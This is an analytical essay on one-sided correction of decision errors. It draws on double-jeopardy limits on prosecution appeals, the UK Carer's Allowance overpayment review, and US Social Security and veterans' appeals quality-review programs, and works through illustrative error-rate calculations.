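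Whether U.S. prosecutors can appeal a ruling for the defendant depends heavily on whether a successful appeal would mean another trial. In *United States v. Wilson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government appeal when a judge had ruled for the defendant after a guilty verdict, because a higher court could restore the verdict without another trial. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the judge acquitted after the jury could not agree, and the Court barred the appeal because success would have led to further proceedings on the facts. Prosecutors can also appeal some other rulings, including sentences and orders for a new trial, as *Appeals by the Prosecution* explains.

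Some other countries let the government appeal an acquittal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Double Jeopardy and Government Appeals of Acquittals* (1987), Canada, New Zealand, India and South Africa allowed such appeals on questions of law, and civil law countries generally allowed government appeals. Levenson (2026), in *Comparative Double Jeopardy*, objects that lawmakers and courts have made exceptions so routinely that they have undercut the protection against double jeopardy.

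A calculation can test how much the case depends on the danger to innocent people. Suppose that prosecutors try 1,000 defendants, of whom 900 are guilty, and that trials convict 70 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent. Juries would then acquit 270 guilty people and 95 innocent ones. If prosecutors could retry everyone acquitted, with the same odds, they would convict another 189 guilty people and about five innocent ones, a ratio of roughly 40 to one, which is far better than Blackstone's ratio requires.

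Under these assumptions, the ten-to-one ratio favors a second trial unless more than about three in ten defendants are innocent. A defense of the ban therefore has to rely on something else, such as the harm of the second trial itself. After counting each new wrongful conviction ten times, the net gain from second trials equals about 141 wrongful acquittals avoided, or about 1.5 for each of the 95 innocent people whom prosecutors would retry. Anyone who thinks that putting an innocent person through a second trial is worse than 1.5 wrongful acquittals should support the ban.

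The assumption of equal odds at each trial overstates prosecutors' chances at a retrial if a weak case stays weak, and understates them if prosecutors learn from the first trial. If prosecutors could appeal only over legal errors, they would retry far fewer people.

### Objections to the ban

Laudan (2006), in *Double Jeopardy and False Acquittals*, calls the asymmetry probably the largest source of avoidable error in the judicial system. The chapter opens with the legal scholar Akhil Amar's view that protecting acquittals from appeal is a windfall for the guilty, and that "a defendant has no vested right to a legal error in his favor". How much error the ban on appealing acquittals causes depends on how many acquittals are wrong and how many of those an appeal would reverse. Court records of convictions don't show either number.

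Other critics worry about how the ban affects trial judges and the law. The legal scholar Kate Stith devoted an article to the asymmetry, *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* (1990). Steinglass lists perverse incentives for trial judges and shifts in the body of the law among the problems.

The worry about judges resembles the one about Prendergast's officials. Suppose a judge is unsure during a trial whether the rules allow a piece of prosecution evidence. If the judge admits it and the jury convicts, the defendant can appeal, and a higher court may overrule the judge. If the judge excludes it and the jury acquits, nobody can appeal. A judge who dislikes being overruled therefore has a reason to exclude it. That reason is weaker before trial, when the government can still appeal.

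Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal improves decisions because judges want to avoid appeals, and that it can work even if few appeals take place. If only defendants can appeal, the threat deters judges from being too harsh but not from being too lenient.

The worry about the law is that one-sided appeals would, over time, move it in defendants' favor. If a judge interprets a defendant's rights too broadly and the jury acquits, the prosecution cannot ask a higher court to correct the interpretation, and other judges may follow it. If a judge interprets them too narrowly and the jury convicts, the defendant can appeal and the higher court may broaden them. But appeal judges who see a question mainly in the cases of convicted people know that ruling for the defendant could free someone guilty, and they may interpret the right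 narrowly for that reason. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't determine which way the law will move.

It may not even protect innocent defendants. Khanna (2001), in *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?*, points out that prosecutors with only one chance to convict may spend more on it. Suppose a conviction is worth $V$ to a prosecutor and an appeal would rescue a lost case with probability $a$. Winning at trial instead of losing is then worth

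$$V - aV = (1-a)V.$$

If $a$ is 0.2, winning at trial is worth $0.8V$ when the prosecutor can appeal and $V$, or 25% more, when appeals are banned. The extra spending may produce better evidence against guilty people, but it may also make the case against an innocent person more persuasive. It can also raise the defendant's legal costs.

Khanna expects these effects to be quite small, and concludes that preventing wrongful convictions and saving legal costs may not be enough to justify the ban. Its supporters, Khanna argues, should look at other reasons, such as restraining prosecutors who act out of self-interest or for political ends. These reasons are of the first kind, about protecting people from power, and do not depend on which rule produces fewer errors.

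*Adjudication Error, Finality, and Asymmetry in the Criminal Law* takes a middle position, treating both convictions and acquittals as final unless there is good reason to reopen them, but giving some preference to undoing wrongful convictions. A legal system could do this by requiring much stronger evidence to reopen an acquittal than a conviction.

In 1987 the Department of Justice thought there were strong policy arguments for letting prosecutors appeal acquittals, but that the original meaning of the Constitution ruled out any appeal that would lead to a new trial for a serious crime. It therefore proposed allowing appeals only after trials without a jury, when the judge's own findings of fact supported a guilty verdict and the only error was about the law. The department acknowledged that more defendants might then choose a jury, which could increase wrongful acquittals.

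### When the argument carries over to other decisions

The invented count can show how much the defense depends on what is being decided. Appeals left 246 wrong refusals and 320 wrong awards, instead of 300 of each. The table weights the two kinds of mistake differently, always counting the less harmful one as one unit.

| How harmful the mistakes are | Total harm before appeals | Total harm after appeals | Share of remaining harm from wrong awards |
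|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong refusal is ten times as bad | 3,300 | 2,780 | 12% |
| Both are equally bad | 600 | 566 | 57% |
| A wrong award is ten times as bad | 3,300 | 3,446 | 93% |

The top row could describe a benefit that people need for rent and food. Appeals remove much of the harm in that case, and most of what remains comes from wrong refusals that nobody appealed. An agency with money to spare might do more good by helping people appeal those refusals than by looking for overpayments.

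The bottom row could describe licenses for surgeons. A good surgeon who is refused a license loses income and can apply again, but a bad surgeon who gets one may injure patients for years. With these numbers, the appeals correct 54 wrong refusals but create 20 wrong awards, and those awards do more harm than the corrections do good. This is true whenever a wrong award is more than 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The licensing body could make its appeals stricter, but the 300 wrong awards it started with would remain.

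A wrongly granted patent lets a company keep competitors out and charge its customers more, and a wrongly released prisoner may attack someone. In both cases, the mistake benefits one private party and can harm another, so protecting the first from the state can leave the second unprotected. Some legal systems therefore give outsiders a limited say, for example by letting them ask for a review of a lenient sentence.

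Criminal acquittals don't fit this comparison well, because a wrongful acquittal can also endanger other people. The Department of Justice's report describes convicting the guilty as a way to protect the innocent for this reason. The case for tolerating wrongful acquittals therefore has to rely on how much worse it is for the state to imprison an innocent person, and on the danger of giving prosecutors unlimited attempts, rather than on the acquittals doing little harm. Both reasons are weaker when applied to a surgeon's license.

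### When a favorable mistake becomes a debt

People also need to rely on decisions. Someone who receives an award may sign a lease or cut their working hours, which they couldn't safely do if the agency could reverse the decision at any time. The legal principle that decisions should stand is called finality, and it is a reason to leave even a wrong award alone. But a benefit agency that fails to notice its mistake may still find it years later and ask for the money back.

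In 2025–26, the UK's Carer's Allowance paid £83.30 a week to people who spent at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. They could also earn up to £196 a week from a job, after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole £83.30 for that week. At these rates, someone who earned £197 every week for a year would exceed the limit by £52 in total and owe £4,331.60.

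The government asked Liz Sayce to investigate after years of complaints. Her *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) found that between 2019 and 2024, DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five claimants who combined caring with paid work. In 2023–24, it identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 of more than £10,000.

The department could have found many of these overpayments earlier. The tax authority sent it alerts when a carer's earnings looked too high, but until 2024–25 the department investigated only about half of them each year, which was enough to exceed the savings target it had set itself. An algorithm picked the alerts that seemed most likely to uncover large sums, while other carers' debts kept growing. At the 2025–26 rate, a carer warned after four weeks would have owed about £333.

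These carers were also unlike the claimants in Prendergast's model, who know when an award is wrong and keep quiet. The regulations allowed officials to average fluctuating earnings, and the government told carers on its website that this might happen. But in 2020, the department issued unpublished guidance to its staff that ended almost all averaging. Sayce found the guidance inconsistent with the regulations. A carer who earned £150 one week and £230 the next had average earnings of £190, which was within the limit. Without averaging, the carer would lose the allowance every second week and owe about £2,166 after a year. Because the guidance was unpublished, a carer in that position could not have known what to report.

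Some of these awards may therefore have been correct. If the department should have averaged the earnings, the payments were right and the later demand for repayment was an unfavorable mistake, which the carer could appeal but might not recognize. Other carers gained nothing even when the award was wrong. About 70 percent of people receiving the allowance also got Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit, and Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so a carer who loses the allowance should get the same amount back in Universal Credit. But the department's two computer systems were not connected, so it could demand repayment of the allowance without paying the Universal Credit it owed.

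The department often added a £50 penalty for negligence, and carers told the review that they had been made to feel like criminals. Some stopped working or gave up a benefit they were entitled to. An early correction would have been better for these people than years of undisturbed payments. People's reliance on mistaken payments is therefore a reason to find favorable mistakes quickly, as well as to limit what an agency can do about old ones.

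### Correcting an award without recovering the money

When an agency has awarded someone too much, it can stop or reduce future payments, and it can separately try to recover past ones. Rules that protect reliance can restrict recovery without restricting changes to future payments. The overpaid person then loses money they were never due, but does not have to repay money they have already spent.

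If an overpayment of Carer's Allowance was the department's fault, the department classes it as "Official Error" and cannot recover it. It normally can recover the money if the claimant failed to report a change. The charity Carers UK and 107 other organizations asked the government to write off large debts where it could have warned the carers sooner.

Sayce did not accept delay as a sufficient reason. The alerts were a second check and did not relieve claimants of their duty to report changes. Government guidance says that public bodies should in principle always pursue overpayments. People also told the review that writing them off would be unfair to carers who had followed the rules and would discourage others from following them. Sayce replied that neither objection applies to people who could not comply. The review therefore recommended treating overpayments as official error when they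 resulted from the faulty guidance or from unclear rules on averaging and expenses.

Lost records caused a further problem. Some carers said they had reported a change and heard nothing. At one point in 2018, the department had a backlog of 104,000 reported changes, and it used to delete documents after 14 months, sometimes before anyone had acted on them. When it investigated years later and found no report, it appears to have assumed that the carer had never made one. Sayce recommended that, in these old cases, the department assume the carer had reported the change unless it could prove otherwise. A time limit on reopening cases would help similarly by stopping an agency from relying on records that the other side can no longer check.

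In the department's *Government Response to the Independent Review*, published in November 2025, ministers accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations fully or in part. They agreed that the averaging guidance had been wrong and dated the error to 2015, earlier than Sayce's focus on 2020 suggested. They did not agree that the rules on expenses were unclear, and they left those cases out. Automatic offsetting against Universal Credit will begin in 2027–28 at the earliest.

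The department started reassessing cases on 13 April 2026. In *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), a statement to Parliament, the government said it expected to review more than 200,000 cases and might reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. The exercise covers overpayments between April 2015 and September 2025. The department already has the information it needs for most cases, so those carers do not have to apply. Carers with older cases whose records it no longer holds will have to know about the exercise and apply through a planned online form.

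A carer whose debt remains recoverable can ask for smaller repayments or a temporary pause. The department can also waive all or part of a debt, but only in exceptional circumstances. Sayce found that few carers got a waiver, given their incomes and how the debts affected them, and the department ordered a review of the process in response. Like an appeal, a waiver mainly helps people who know they can ask for one.

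## The case for checking decisions nobody has appealed

The UK government began reassessing carers' debts only after years of complaints. Advocates of checking want authorities to look for their own mistakes routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. They first made this argument on behalf of people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal. It also applies to favorable mistakes, because checking decisions at random will turn up both kinds.

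### Errors that hearings miss

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients had a right to a hearing before the government stopped their benefits. According to Simon's *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration*, the Court's idea of fairness centered on claims that individuals bring to get relief for themselves. Many people never brought such a claim. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) cites a 1965 study of several hundred people denied aid, only two of whom knew enough about hearings to use them.

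The law professor Jerry Mashaw wrote a 1973 report and a 1974 article on what he called the "management side" of due process. As Marcus and colleagues recount, he argued that hearings work for a claimant who is "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful" at presenting facts, and that few welfare claimants were like that. A judge who waits for the parties to point out errors will therefore miss many of them. Mashaw wanted agencies to take responsibility for accuracy by setting standards, continually auditing decisions against them, and using training and extra staff to fix recurring problems.

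Mashaw wrote the 1973 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS adopted the idea that June as Recommendation 73-3, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*. It noted that claimants often lack the money or help to pursue an appeal, and advised agencies to measure the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions statistically. It recommended separate measures of whether officials decided correctly, gathered enough evidence and followed the procedure. It also advised agencies to find out whether a claimant's resources, social status or access to a representative affects the result. Appeals cannot show this if people without help rarely file them. ACUS based its advice on the difficulties of people whose claims fail, but an agency that measures accuracy has to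 count its wrong awards too.

How much an agency should spend on checking decisions depends on what a mistake costs. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, started with a simple calculation for US disability benefits. An average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. If each mistake wasted $30,000, raising accuracy by one percentage point would save $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60 percent more on administration.

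Mashaw then rejected the calculation, because a wrong decision leaves $30,000 with the wrong party without destroying it. The real loss depends on how far the claimant is from the borderline of the legal definition of disability. Paying a healthy athlete or refusing someone in a coma does great harm, while a mistake in either direction about a borderline claimant does little. This supports looking mainly for clear errors. Mashaw also considered telling judges to favor one side in close cases, but found nothing in the disability program to show which side. Applying Blackstone's ratio to these benefits would therefore need some other justification.

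### The same argument about social media

Platforms decide far more cases than any benefits agency. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, criticizes regulators and scholars for picturing moderation as a court, where a platform applies rules to one post at a time and then hears appeals. Douek argues that giving users more appeal rights produces "accountability theatre" at the scale and speed of social media. The important choices come earlier, when a company designs its systems. For example, an engineer who sets the confidence threshold for automatically removing posts affects millions of them without deciding any individual case.

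Meta set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. Douek argues that the board's focus on notice, reasons and individual appeals misses aggregate harms, broken AI and operational mistakes. Douek proposes that platforms publish annual moderation plans and compliance reports and carry out quality assurance, and that a government agency audit them.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a 2023 reply to Douek in the Harvard Law Review Forum, Klonick agrees that moderation is a system and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. Much of the reply disputes Douek's account of earlier research, which Klonick says had long described moderation in these terms. More importantly, Klonick objects to treating individual rights and systemic reform as alternatives, because individual decisions are part of the system. Human moderators' rulings on posts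 that users flag help change the automatic filters. A platform that cut back on individual review would lose some of that information, and its users would lose protections that campaigners had struggled to win.

Klonick also doubts that reports and audits would end the theater, citing research on factories where closer observation led people to hide what they were doing. A government agency with power over moderation could also threaten free speech. A benefits agency that checks its own awards doesn't pose that danger, but its checks can still become theater, as a veterans' agency later showed.

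*The New Due Process* comes close to the combination that Klonick wants, though its subject is American state courts. In a typical case, a company with a lawyer sues an individual without one. About nine in ten people sued over a debt never answer the complaint, and about 70 percent of these cases end in a default judgment, in which the court rules for the company because the defendant did not respond. Some defendants do not know about the case, because the person paid to deliver the papers threw them away and swore they had been delivered. A mistaken default judgment favors the company, and the person it harms may not know about it.

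Checkers do not always catch the errors in decisions that nobody contests. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have reviewed proposed default judgments in some kinds of debt case since 2015. Marcus and colleagues report that more than 10 percent of the judgments still had legal defects that should have prevented them or substantially reduced the amount, and that another 30 percent had problems serious enough to require the company suing to refile or amend its papers.

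Marcus and colleagues want to keep the hearing but have judges ask about facts that an unrepresented person doesn't know to mention, such as whether a tenant had told the landlord about a broken heater. They also want courts to monitor their own decisions for recurring errors. The Supreme Court has already supported part of this approach in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). A court had jailed a father for a year over unpaid child support without properly establishing whether he could pay. The Supreme Court did not require the state to give him a lawyer, but it found the procedure inadequate and suggested safeguards including a form asking parents about their finances. Such a form protects every parent who fills it in, including those who would never have appealed.

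In a companion article, Engstrom and others (2026) argue that this kind of management will often be more accurate and efficient than leaving everything to the parties. They also warn that some versions may violate due process, while others may be constitutionally required.

### How a US agency reviews its own awards

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the main US disability benefits, already checks decisions that nobody has appealed. A state agency makes the first decision on a claim. If the claim is refused, the claimant can ask the state agency to reconsider and can then get a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA employee whose independence the law protects. After that, the claimant can appeal to the SSA's Appeals Council and then to a federal court. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget notes that the SSA itself cannot formally appeal an award.

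The Appeals Council can open a case on its own initiative instead. SSA draws some decisions at random to see whether judges and their staff are following its policy, and uses the results for training. The offices that pay the benefits can also refer an award to the council. The Social Security Administration's *Own-Motion Review on Appeals Council's Initiative* (2022) sets out what happens next:

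1. An analyst reads the evidence and the decision, listens to the recording of the hearing if necessary, and recommends whether the council should step in.
2. If the analyst recommends review, two of the council's judges must both agree. The council has to act within 60 days of the hearing decision.
3. If the analyst sees no need for review and a more senior official agrees, the case goes to the office that pays the benefit.

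The council may uphold, change or reverse a decision, or send it back for a new hearing. Under the rules in force in 1984, it could take a case only if the judge had abused their discretion, made a legal error or lacked substantial evidence, or if the case raised a broad question of policy or procedure. So the council could not reverse an award merely because its members would have refused the claim.

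If the council intends to award the benefit in full or order a new hearing, it can send the claimant its decision or order, which also serves as notice of the review. Otherwise it has to send a separate notice first, and staff allow 35 days for a reply. A claimant who is about to lose an award can therefore object beforehand, and one whose case goes back to a judge can argue it at the new hearing.

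This review takes place before SSA pays. Around 1980, the agency's quality reviewers looked at awards only after payment, to avoid keeping claimants waiting, and by then, according to Mashaw, it was too late to correct a wrong award. Mashaw doubted that the time saved was worth it. In one of his illustrations, judges decide 100,000 cases a year, awards last 60 months on average, and reviewing cases before payment cuts errors by 2 percent instead of 1 percent. If those are percentages of all decisions, the earlier review prevents another 1,000 mistakes, or 60,000 months of wrongly paid or wrongly withheld benefits. If a month's delay is as bad as a month of error, the earlier review is worthwhile unless it delays the average case by more than about 18 days.

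### The judges under Bellmon review

SSA's first large attempt to find mistaken awards this way ended in court. In 1980, Congress ordered the agency to resume own-motion review, in a provision named after Senator Bellmon. Congress was worried that administrative law judges were overturning too many refusals and that some made awards far more often than others. An agency study found that the Appeals Council would have changed awards more often when they came from judges with above-average award rates.

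The agency therefore chose most cases by judge rather than at random. From October 1981, it planned to review every award by the 106 judges, about 13 percent of the total, who granted at least 70 percent of claims. Of the cases it intended to review, 63 percent would come from individually selected judges and 21 percent from a national random sample. The rest would be awards by new judges and cases referred by another SSA office.

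The agency later sorted the selected judges by their "own-motion rate", the share of their awards that the council acted to correct. It reviewed 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a judge's awards, depending on this rate. At first, a judge could leave the program by keeping the rate at 5 percent for three consecutive months. The agency soon replaced that target with a rate close to that of the national random sample. It also planned counseling for judges with high rates, but the counseling never took place. It warned that it would consider "other steps" if a judge did not improve, which judges took to mean disciplinary charges and possibly dismissal.

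Louis Hays, the official in charge, reviewed only awards because claimants already appealed many refusals, whereas mistaken awards would otherwise go uncorrected. But there was evidence of significant problems among the refusals that claimants did not appeal. An internal working group had advised including some refusals in the review to avoid bias, and the agency's lawyers also suggested it, but Hays decided against it.

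The judges' association sued. In *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*, decided in September 1984, a federal judge, Green (1984), found an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", meaning the share of claims that judges granted. Hays had told the judges that people saw their rates as "untenable", had called a decline "good news" in a memo, and had a performance plan that mentioned reducing the rates. He said the goal was accuracy, which might result in fewer awards. Green found no evidence that any judge had consciously given in to pressure, but concluded that common sense suggested the pressure might have changed some results in close cases that depended on subjective judgments.

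Green held that the program had violated the spirit of the law protecting the judges' independence, "if no specific provision thereof". The judges did not get a court order, because the agency had already changed the program. In April 1982 it had stopped using award rates to choose which judges to review, and in June 1984 it ended the review of individual judges. It expanded the random sample of awards and began sampling refusals that nobody had appealed. Green dismissed the case, calling random selection of both awards and refusals a more equitable way to pursue accuracy.

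### Does looking for mistaken awards lead judges to refuse?

The own-motion rate counted only awards, so a judge could lower it by refusing close claims. Suppose a judge makes 100 awards, 85 of them clear and 15 close, and the council would correct two of the clear ones and six of the close ones. The judge's rate is 8 percent. If the judge refused all 15 close claims, the rate would fall to 2 out of 85, or 2.4 percent, well below the program's original target. Nine people whose awards would have survived review would then get nothing unless they appealed.

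Here making an award is risky, the reverse of Prendergast's model, in which complaints make refusing risky and officials give in. One judge testified that he practiced "defensive adjudication" to protect himself. Two judges in Fort Smith, Arkansas, where the award rate was about 90 percent, testified that an official had told them they would stay under scrutiny until they came down to the national average of 45 to 55 percent. The official said he had only answered a question about the average. Mashaw had already considered setting such quotas openly and rejected them, because they would make claimants compete for a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies.

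None of this measures how many claims judges refused because of the program. The court record suggests that the agency's overall award rate fell in fiscal year 1981 but not in fiscal year 1982, and the program started at the beginning of fiscal year 1982. This is some evidence against a large, immediate effect. But the program covered only about one judge in eight at first, so even a large change in those judges' decisions might not have shown up in the national rate.

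The agency pointed to a different trend, a gradual narrowing of the gap in own-motion rates between the selected judges and the random sample, and took it as a sign that decisions had improved. The gap would also have narrowed if the selected judges had started refusing close claims. It would probably have narrowed somewhat even if they had changed nothing, because some judges with unusually high rates had just been unlucky in the months before the agency selected them.

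Reviewers found real mistakes at Fort Smith, where many decisions did not explain what the judge had considered. An official testified that one judge there wrote markedly better decisions after training, and nobody had threatened to discipline him for the earlier ones. So an agency can look for mistaken awards without telling judges to make fewer awards. The Bellmon program selected judges because they made many awards, reviewed only their awards and hinted at punishment, each of which gave judges a reason to refuse claims.

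*Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka*, Dehavenon's study of public assistance in New York City, lists "quality control" among the causes of churning, in which the city closed people's cases for administrative reasons and later reopened them.

### An experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from US veterans who have been refused benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions and sent them to a team of staff attorneys. If an attorney found a legal error, the team wrote a memo so that the judge could correct the opinion before the board issued it. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that courts later overturned.

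The board chose which drafts to review at random, so the reviewed drafts should have started out no better or worse than the others. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could therefore estimate the effect of review by comparing later outcomes for the two groups, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won, and with so many cases the estimates were precise enough to make a sizable effect unlikely.

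Ho and colleagues blame the way the board measured success. It had a target for accuracy, which its own reviewers measured. A reviewer who pointed out more errors would improve more opinions but make the board look less accurate. The researchers concluded from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, who had been in charge of quality review at the board, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the board used the program to satisfy Congress and other overseers "with the appearance of accuracy". Klonick expected very similar theater from audits of social media companies.

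The result is strong evidence against this program but weaker evidence against random review in general. The study measured success by appeals and reversals, which would not change if a reviewer caught an overgenerous award. It also could not detect an improvement that the program made to all opinions equally. If judges took more care because any draft might be selected, unreviewed drafts would have improved as much as reviewed ones.

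Ames and colleagues were pessimistic about leaving the task to agencies, and Medical Xpress (2019) quotes their "sobering picture" of an agency's ability to develop such programs internally. But they don't want to abandon quality assurance. They want courts and outside groups to put pressure on agencies while the agencies improve their own management, and they base their proposals on a pilot that Ames designed at the board. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits*, a report by Congress's auditors, the board was still checking a random sample of drafts every month and using the results to calculate its accuracy.

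### What a sample can do for someone who was wronged

Checking a random sample of decisions does not directly help people whose cases fall outside it. In the invented example of 10,000 claims, where the agency made 300 mistakes in each direction, checking a random tenth would find about 30 wrong refusals and 30 wrong awards. The other wrongly refused people, about 270 of them, would be no better off. Appeals in the same example corrected 54 wrong refusals.

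A sample can also help people whose cases were not in it if it reveals a common cause. Suppose that 100 of the 300 wrong refusals came from one faulty instruction to staff, like the guidance that stopped officials from averaging carers' earnings. About ten of those 100 would appear in the sample. If reviewers recognized the pattern, the agency could withdraw the instruction and search its files for the other 90. Unlike appeals, a sample could also reveal an instruction that caused overpayments.

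The sample would also give the agency a rough measure of its mistakes. It would contain about 600 awards, enough to estimate the true rate of wrong awards, 5 percent, to within about two percentage points.

An agency can check a sample of its decisions and still keep hearings and court review, because checking a decision doesn't limit anyone's right to contest it. Some people would object to losing their hearing even if checking made every decision correct. Marcus and colleagues would keep the hearing because quality assurance cannot give people the dignity of being heard, and because standard forms, which help courts collect the right facts, leave people less room to tell their story in their own way. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* also defends the role of the federal courts, even though they review only about 3 percent of Social Security judges' decisions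 and doubts about that role go back to Mashaw.

### Designing the check

The Bellmon program is a good reason to sample refusals as well as awards. If reviewers had also counted wrong refusals, the judge in the example would have gained nothing by turning down 15 close claims. Turning them down would have avoided 6 mistaken awards but created 9 mistaken refusals, raising the judge's errors from 8 to 11.

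This protection works only if reviewers call those nine refusals wrong, and they may not. Mashaw thought that most claims reaching a hearing were so close that either answer could count as accurate. A reviewer who asks only whether substantial evidence supports a decision might have upheld all nine awards and would uphold all nine refusals too. The judge could then refuse close claims without adding to the count of errors. An agency that samples both awards and refusals should therefore also watch whether judges refuse more claims once the checks begin, and find out why if they do.

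Random selection treats every judge the same, and it is the only simple way to learn how often decisions are wrong. Reviewers who choose the most suspicious files will find more mistakes for the same work. In the invented count, they might find 100 errors in the 500 most doubtful awards, compared with about 25 in a random sample of 500. But they could infer little about the other 5,500 awards from the 20 percent error rate in those files. An agency can use both methods, as long as it reports the results separately and chooses suspicious files by their contents rather than by which judge signed them.

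Reviewers may also be influenced by the original result. SSA's analysts read the judge's decision before recommending whether to review it. A reviewer who got only the evidence would have to reach an independent conclusion, which the agency could compare with the judge's. This would repeat much of the work and would not test whether the judge's explanation was adequate. It would also measure disagreement rather than error. Giving some files to two reviewers would help distinguish disagreement from error. If reviewers disagreed with the judge in 20 percent of cases and with each other in 15 percent, much of the apparent error would reflect how hard the cases were.

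The hardest choice is how to use the results. ACUS wanted agencies to be able to identify individual decision-makers, where appropriate, to reward success and improve performance. At SSA, that kind of information became a threat to the judges. At the veterans' board, the organization itself needed a good score, and its own staff did the scoring. An agency can reduce both problems by using the sample for training and for correcting faulty instructions, and by having people outside the management chain count the errors.

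Keeping the sample separate from discipline has a drawback, because some decision-makers are bad at the job. An official testified that one Fort Smith judge had said he did not read the agency's regulations. The agency could still have acted against such a judge, but only by proving good cause at a hearing before an independent board, with evidence about that judge's own decisions.

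## How many favorable mistakes go unappealed

Appeals cannot show whether an agency makes few or many favorable mistakes. If it makes few, leaving them uncorrected does little harm, and the dispute over one-sided correction hardly matters in practice.

The Social Security Administration has monitored the judges who hear disability claims using an "agree rate," the share of appealed decisions in which the Appeals Council found no reason to step in. GAO's *Social Security Disability* points out that the rate does not reflect the accuracy of decisions that claimants did not appeal. In fiscal year 2016, only about 2.6 percent of appeals concerned decisions fully or partly in the claimant's favor. If a judge granted every claim, however weak, almost none of those decisions would be appealed, and the council would have little opportunity to disagree.

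The success rate of appeals is no better a guide, because it depends on who appeals. Suppose 100 people appeal and 40 win. The agency then introduces a simpler form, which brings in 300 more appeals, 30 of them successful. The success rate falls from 40 percent to 17.5 percent, although the accuracy of the agency's original decisions has not changed.

Differences between decision-makers can show that some decisions are wrong, but not whether the mistakes favor claimants. After allowing for other factors, GAO found that judges appointed in the late 1990s awarded benefits at about 1.5 times the rate of judges appointed after 2010. Unless all the extra awards were in cases too close to have one right answer, some judges were making mistakes. The earlier appointees may have been too generous, or the later ones too strict.

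### Estimating errors from a random sample

To find out how many favorable mistakes go unappealed, someone has to decide a random sample of cases again, including both awards and refusals. Suppose an agency makes 30,000 awards and 20,000 refusals a year.

1. The agency draws 400 awards and 400 refusals at random.
2. Reviewers decide each case afresh. They disagree with 24 of the awards (6 percent) and 32 of the refusals (8 percent).
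3. The agency multiplies each rate by the number of decisions. That gives 1,800 wrong awards and 1,600 wrong refusals. A refusal is more likely to be wrong than an award, but there are more wrong awards because there are more awards.
4. It works out a margin of error. For a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ cases, the usual 95 percent margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

5. It compares the estimates with what appeals found. If appeals overturned 250 refusals and no awards, they caught about 16 percent of the wrong refusals and none of the wrong awards.

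The margin of error in this example is 2.3 percentage points for awards and 2.7 for refusals. The true number of wrong awards could therefore be from about 1,100 to 2,500, and the number of wrong refusals from about 1,070 to 2,130. The agency has learned that it makes many mistakes of both kinds and that appeals miss most of them, but it still doesn't know which kind is more common. To be confident about a gap of 200, it would have to review several thousand awards and several thousand refusals.

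The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw, and reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they notice 80 percent of the decisions that really are wrong, but also object to 4 percent of the sound ones. If $p$ is now the true error rate, the share of decisions they object to is

$$0.8p + 0.04(1-p).$$

For this to equal 6 percent, $p$ must be about 2.6 percent, which means about 790 wrong awards instead of 1,800. The same correction reduces wrong refusals from 1,600 to about 1,050, so they are now the more common mistake. When real mistakes are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce most of the disagreements.

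### Disability awards in the United States

Since fiscal year 2011, SSA has reviewed a random sample of its judges' awards before payment. *Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable Hearing Decisions* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2017) covers five years of these reviews, which included 26,177 awards, or 1.4 percent of the total. Reviewers let about four in five stand and selected the rest for further review.

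Of the 3,692 awards sampled in 2011, reviewers took up 809, or 22 percent, and sent most of those for a new hearing. After all the hearings and appeals, 175 claimants, or 4.7 percent of the sample, had lost their awards. The figure was 6 percent in each of the next two years. So the error rate for 2011 is 22 percent if an error means that a reviewer objected, and about 5 percent if it means that the claimant ended up with nothing. Neither figure is exact, because some objections concerned how a judge had explained a sound decision, and some claimants kept a smaller award, for instance when a new decision set a later starting date for the disability.

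Judges made 446,367 awards that year. If 4.7 percent of them would have failed in the same way, 21,000 people, give or take 3,000, received benefits that a full review would have taken away. The estimate is rough because the sample included at least 350 cases from every region, regardless of its size, and left out some kinds of cases, such as those that federal courts had sent back.

Reviewers found fault with these awards almost as often as with decisions that claimants had appealed. In 2011, the council sent 18 percent of the sampled awards back for a new hearing. According to the Social Security Administration's *AC Remands as a Percentage of all AC Dispositions*, it also sent back 21 percent of the appealed cases. But it sent back 26,909 appealed cases and only 665 sampled awards, so anyone who counted the cases sent back would have thought that nearly all the faulty decisions were refusals.

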